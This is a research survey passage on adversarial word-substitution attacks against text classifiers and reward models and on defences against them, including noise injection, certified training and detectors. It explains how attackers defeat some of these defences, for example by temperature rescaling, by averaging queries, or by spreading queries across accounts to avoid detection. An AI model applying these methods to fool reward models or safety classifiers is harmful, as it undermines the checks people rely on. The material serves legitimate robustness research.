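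Training can have the same effect by accident. Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT, a training method from computer vision meant to make models resist attacks. It appeared to triple accuracy under TextFooler, to 56.5%. They traced the improvement to one step, gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradients used to update the model. This step made the model almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction. Adding it to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%.

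### Restoring the signal

An attacker can undo the change by applying another temperature to the model's outputs. Raina and colleagues chose this temperature on a set of labelled, unaltered texts to make the rescaled probabilities fit the correct labels as well as possible. They then ran each attack using the rescaled probabilities. The table gives the original model's accuracy on the resulting texts.

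| Model | No attack | TextFooler | TextFooler, rescaled | PWWS | PWWS, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 17.8% | – | 20.4% | – |
| Made overconfident | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Gradient normalisation only | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

Nearly all the apparent robustness disappeared. This simple calibration did not work for an underconfident model, whose average confidence was 50.00007%. A second method, searching for the temperature at which an attack succeeds most often, did work. It requires running attacks, and Raina and colleagues note that the many similar queries are more likely to attract attention than requests to classify ordinary texts.

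Rescaling requires the logits or precise probabilities. In the toy example, rounding the score to 1.0000 removes the information needed. But if the service also returned the unrounded probability of "positive", about 3.1 × 10^−17, the attacker could take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, get 38, and divide by 20 to recover the original total of 1.9. If the scores are too coarse for rescaling, a label-only attack can show whether the model is still easy to fool.

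Another option is to attack an ordinary model and submit the resulting texts to the overconfident one. Raina and colleagues found that this lowered DDi-AT's accuracy, but by less than rescaling did.

Raina and colleagues also propose a defence that still worked after rescaling. Training with a temperature of 200 and gradient normalisation raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and under PWWS from 21.4% to 31.5%, measured after calibration. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by one point. They suggest that the high temperature makes the model push the logits of different labels further apart, so the label is harder to change. That can't be the full explanation, because multiplying all the logits by the same number also multiplies the effect of every substitution, as in the toy example. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

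### Adding noise

A defender can also make the score unreliable. AdvFooler, a defence by Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, adds fresh random noise inside the network every time it processes a text. For small noise, the importance an attacker measures is roughly

I(w_i) + ε,

where I(w_i) is the deletion score without noise and ε is a normally distributed error with mean zero. The error is larger when the defender adds more noise or when the output is more sensitive to the layer that receives it. If the errors are large compared with the differences between words, the attack starts with the wrong ones. In one news text, "Yesterday" overtook "Airlines" as the most important word.

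AdvFooler's noise adds less than 3% to the running time, and the defender can apply it to a model that is already trained. With BERT on IMDB, it raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 11.9% to 49.1%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by only 0.2 points. TextFooler's average number of queries rose from 439 to 2,759.

But the error has mean zero, so an attacker can submit each text M times and average the scores, which divides the typical error by √M. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. Hoang and colleagues tested it with TextFooler, first under the usual limit of 50 queries per word of text and then with ten times as many.

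| Accuracy of BERT under TextFooler | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.8% | 11.9% |
| AdvFooler | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| AdvFooler, attack averages, same limit | 70.2% | 59.7% |
| AdvFooler, attack averages, ten times the limit | 41.0% | 41.2% |

Under the usual query limit, averaging made the attack weaker because the attack ran out of queries. Under the higher limit, averaging removed most of AdvFooler's benefit on AG News. Much of the benefit remained on IMDB, so either the noise did more there than hide the score or the higher limit was still too low. The IMDB comparison uses the 49.1% from Hoang and colleagues' main results. Their table on averaging gives 40.7%, which is the figure for a different attack, BERT-Attack, in the main results.

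Hoang and colleagues' conclusion that averaging is of limited practical use holds only if something other than the noise stops the attacker from sending more queries. On image classifiers, *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that averaging 5 or 10 queries weakened such defences even when the total number of queries stayed the same. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) attributes the protection to the size of the defender's noise relative to the changes the attacker makes while searching. Replacing a word is a fairly large change, so a defender may need a lot of noise to hide its effect.

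Other defences randomise the text itself. RanMASK hides random words and SAFER replaces words with random synonyms. Both combine the model's predictions on many such copies, which makes them slow. Classifying the IMDB test set took Hoang and colleagues 75 seconds with plain BERT, 77 with AdvFooler and about 1,750 with either RanMASK or SAFER. Masking can also reduce accuracy on unaltered texts, as the benchmark *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) found. In Hoang and colleagues' tests on AG News, RanMASK had 54.6% accuracy under TextFooler when it masked 90% of the words, but its accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 95.1% to 90.1%. When it masked only 30%, accuracy on unaltered texts was 93.5%, but accuracy under attack was 24.1%, lower than with no defence.

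### Attacking the whole system

Randomising a text can break an existing adversarial example, and it can also mislead the search for a new one. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) measured the two effects separately, using BERT on SST-2. In one test, the attack queried the undefended classifier, and the defence processed only the finished texts. In the other, every query went through the defence. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, which was 36.2% without a defence.

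| Defence | Applied to finished texts | Applied to every query |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 25% of words with random synonyms | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Translate into another language and back | 76.6% | 36.0% |

Translation looked like the better defence on finished texts, but it gave no protection once the attack could query the complete system. This is probably because a translation program usually gives the same output for the same input, so the attack still receives a consistent score and can search for texts that fool the translator and the classifier together. Hauser and colleagues' post-processing was tested only on finished texts, but it may resist such an attack better because its replacements are random.

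With random synonyms, the attack did worse when its queries passed through the defence, because the scores were misleading. The paper also tested averaging over five randomised copies against a defence that randomises only texts a detector flags as suspicious. This lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 72.3% to 65.8% on SST-2 and from 89.2% to 87.3% on IMDB. The paper concludes that averaging works less well on text than on images, but five copies reduce the typical error only by a factor of about 2.2, whereas a hundred would reduce it by a factor of ten.

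### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training is meant to change how the model responds to the substitutes themselves. In the simplest version, the defender attacks a trained model, adds the altered texts to the training data with their original labels, and trains again.

The early results were modest. Alzantot and colleagues found no gain. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%, and Zang and colleagues reduced the success rate of their swarm attack by about three percentage points. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* reports larger improvements, from 16.9% to 34.6% on MR and from 12.4% to 34.2% on IMDB, but TextFooler still fooled the model on most texts.

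One obstacle to training on altered texts is how many there are. Jia and colleagues calculated that the median IMDB review has 10^31 variants under their substitution rules, and the review with the most has 10^271. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of these, and a later attack can search the rest. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, adding altered texts to the training data raised accuracy under a genetic attack from 8% to 35% on IMDB and from 41% to 71% on SNLI, where the sentences are short and have far fewer variants.

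Random replacements take less computation to produce than adversarial examples because they need no search. Hauser and colleagues used them in training to prepare the model for their post-processing. On AG News, this cut TextFooler's success rate by more than half compared with post-processing alone, but again only in tests where the attack did not query the complete system.

Training against one attack also gives limited protection against others. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa on misspelled texts from DeepWordBug. Accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, but under TextFooler it rose only from 17.8% to 22.4%.

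In 2026, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* studied this transfer on newer models, including a three-billion-parameter reward model built from Llama 3.2. The attacker edits a bad answer until the model scores it above a good answer to the same prompt. In a separate test, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into the good answer and succeeds if the score rises. The table shows how often each attack succeeded after different kinds of training. "Simple edits" insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.

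| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps from a masked language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on one kind of edit helped against other kinds but did little against inserted text. For a reranker, a model that orders search results, training on simple edits raised the success rate of attacks that insert sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%. Combining the methods gave the broadest protection, usually without making the models worse at their normal task.

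The swaps from a masked language model are the closest to BAE and BERT-Attack, and no training method brought their success rate below 96% on the reward model. The attack used a beam of 16 texts and scored up to 256 candidates per step. Combined training raised the average number of steps from 49 to 83, or from roughly 12,000 scored texts to 21,000. With a limit of a few thousand queries, many of these attacks would have failed and the model would have looked much safer. The paper also warns that small attack budgets can make a model seem more robust than it is.

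### Guarantees for every allowed substitution

Certified training avoids the search. Jia and colleagues calculate limits on the model's output that hold for every combination of allowed substitutes. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case within those limits, no attack that follows the substitution rules can change the model's prediction.

In the toy review, the lowest weights available at the three positions are 1.1 for "lousy", 0.1 for "slow" and −0.3 for "lengthy". Adding the bias of −1.4 gives the lowest possible total, −0.5. The original review has the highest, 1.9. Because the range extends below zero, the defender cannot guarantee the label. If the bias were −0.8, the lowest total would be 0.1, and the defender could prove with this one calculation that all 27 versions of the review keep the label "negative".

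For a neural network, Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation. Each word has a vector φ(w), and the word at position i has a set S_i of allowed words, including the original. For every coordinate j of the vector, they record the lowest and highest values:

ℓ_ij = min φ(w)_j and u_ij = max φ(w)_j, over all words w in S_i.

These ranges form a box that contains the vectors of all the allowed words. The method then calculates the lowest and highest possible value of every unit in the next layer, and repeats this for each layer up to the output. This takes about as much computation as running the network normally, however many combinations there are.

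The final range is usually too wide because the box contains many points that don't correspond to any word, and because the method doesn't track how values depend on one another. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1, then a − a is always 0, but treating the two terms as separate ranges gives −1 to 1. A text without a certificate may therefore still be safe.

Jia and colleagues make the ranges narrower by including them in training. They minimise

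(1 − κ) · L + κ · U,

where L is the ordinary training error, U is the largest error the ranges allow, and κ sets the balance. They start with artificially small boxes and enlarge them as training proceeds. The resulting networks kept about 75% accuracy under attack on both IMDB and SNLI.

A certificate is valid even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, and whether or not the score is informative. But it covers only the listed substitutes. Jia and colleagues take theirs from the counter-fitted embeddings, so the guarantee does not extend to misspellings, insertions or words from HowNet. It also assumes that every listed substitute preserves the label. If the list contains a word that reverses the meaning, certified training teaches the model to keep the same label when the meaning is reversed.

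The method has worked mostly on small networks. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers and become useless for BERT. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) adds that the method does not apply to models that split words into pieces, as BERT does.

Researchers disagree about how much certification lowers ordinary accuracy. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), which developed the same idea in parallel, reports accuracy comparable to that of normally trained networks. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* lists lower accuracy as a drawback and attributes it to the wide ranges.

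SAFER, the defence that uses random synonyms, can also provide certificates and works with any network. If one label wins the vote among the random copies by a large enough margin, no allowed substitution can change the result. Estimates of how much accuracy SAFER loses vary widely. Hoang and colleagues measured almost no loss on IMDB, while *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* found a drop from 86.2% to 79.0% on MR. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER's accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as it gained some robustness. The loss probably depends on how many synonyms SAFER may use. The causal intervention paper's own method certified 76.5% of IMDB texts and 90.6% of Yelp texts.

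Work on certification against word substitution continues in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026).

### Detecting altered texts

Attacks tend to introduce rare words, which a defender can look for. FGWS, a detector from 2021, replaces rare words with more common synonyms and checks whether the model's confidence changes. It depends on the attack using rare words, and BAE often doesn't.

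Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, look for words that don't fit their context. They use ELECTRA, a language model whose training consisted of spotting words that another model had replaced. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens and computes

[F_c(x) − F_c(x with those tokens masked)]²,

where c is the label the target model gave to the incoming text. A large value suggests an attack, because adversarial examples often depend on a few replaced words, while an ordinary text usually keeps its label without its five oddest ones. The detector needs only two queries to the target model.

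The next table gives the share of adversarial examples against BERT that each detector caught on AG News, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary texts. WDR, the third detector, deletes each word in turn and looks for unusual changes in confidence, much as an attacker does when ranking words.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| WDR | 96.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
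| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

On all three datasets tested, RTD-Guard also caught at least 96% of the texts from a version of TextFooler with stricter similarity and grammar checks. The stricter checks therefore did not stop ELECTRA from detecting the replacements.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for a service that receives few attacks. If 10 of 10,000 texts are adversarial, the detector would flag nearly all 10, along with about 1,000 ordinary texts. Zhu and colleagues also tested only texts from attacks that did not account for the detector. ELECTRA is publicly available, so an attacker could use it to reject suspicious substitutes before querying the target.

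*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* tested an attack of this kind on a different detector, a BERT classifier trained on adversarial and ordinary texts. On MR, TextFooler succeeded on 80.4% of texts, and the detector caught 81.8% of TextFooler's examples. These rates suggest that attacks on about 15% of texts would both fool the target model and escape detection. When the attack itself required every altered text to pass the detector, it succeeded on 39.8%. On IMDB, the corresponding figures were about 15% and 41.9%.

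For BERT-Attack on MR, the same calculation predicts about 21%, but the adapted attack reached only 15.4%. An attacker who knows about the detector can always run the ordinary attack, so they shouldn't do worse than one who doesn't know about it. The adapted attack was therefore not the best possible, perhaps because it also rejected intermediate texts that later changes would have made natural.

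A service could instead try to detect the attack's queries, since the texts submitted while ranking words and trying substitutes are nearly all close copies of one another. Raina and colleagues mention detecting and blocking such queries, but they did not test a detector. An attacker could try to avoid detection by spreading the queries over several accounts or mixing them with unrelated texts. A person revising a draft also submits many similar versions, and attacks that need only a few dozen queries would be harder to tell apart from such use.
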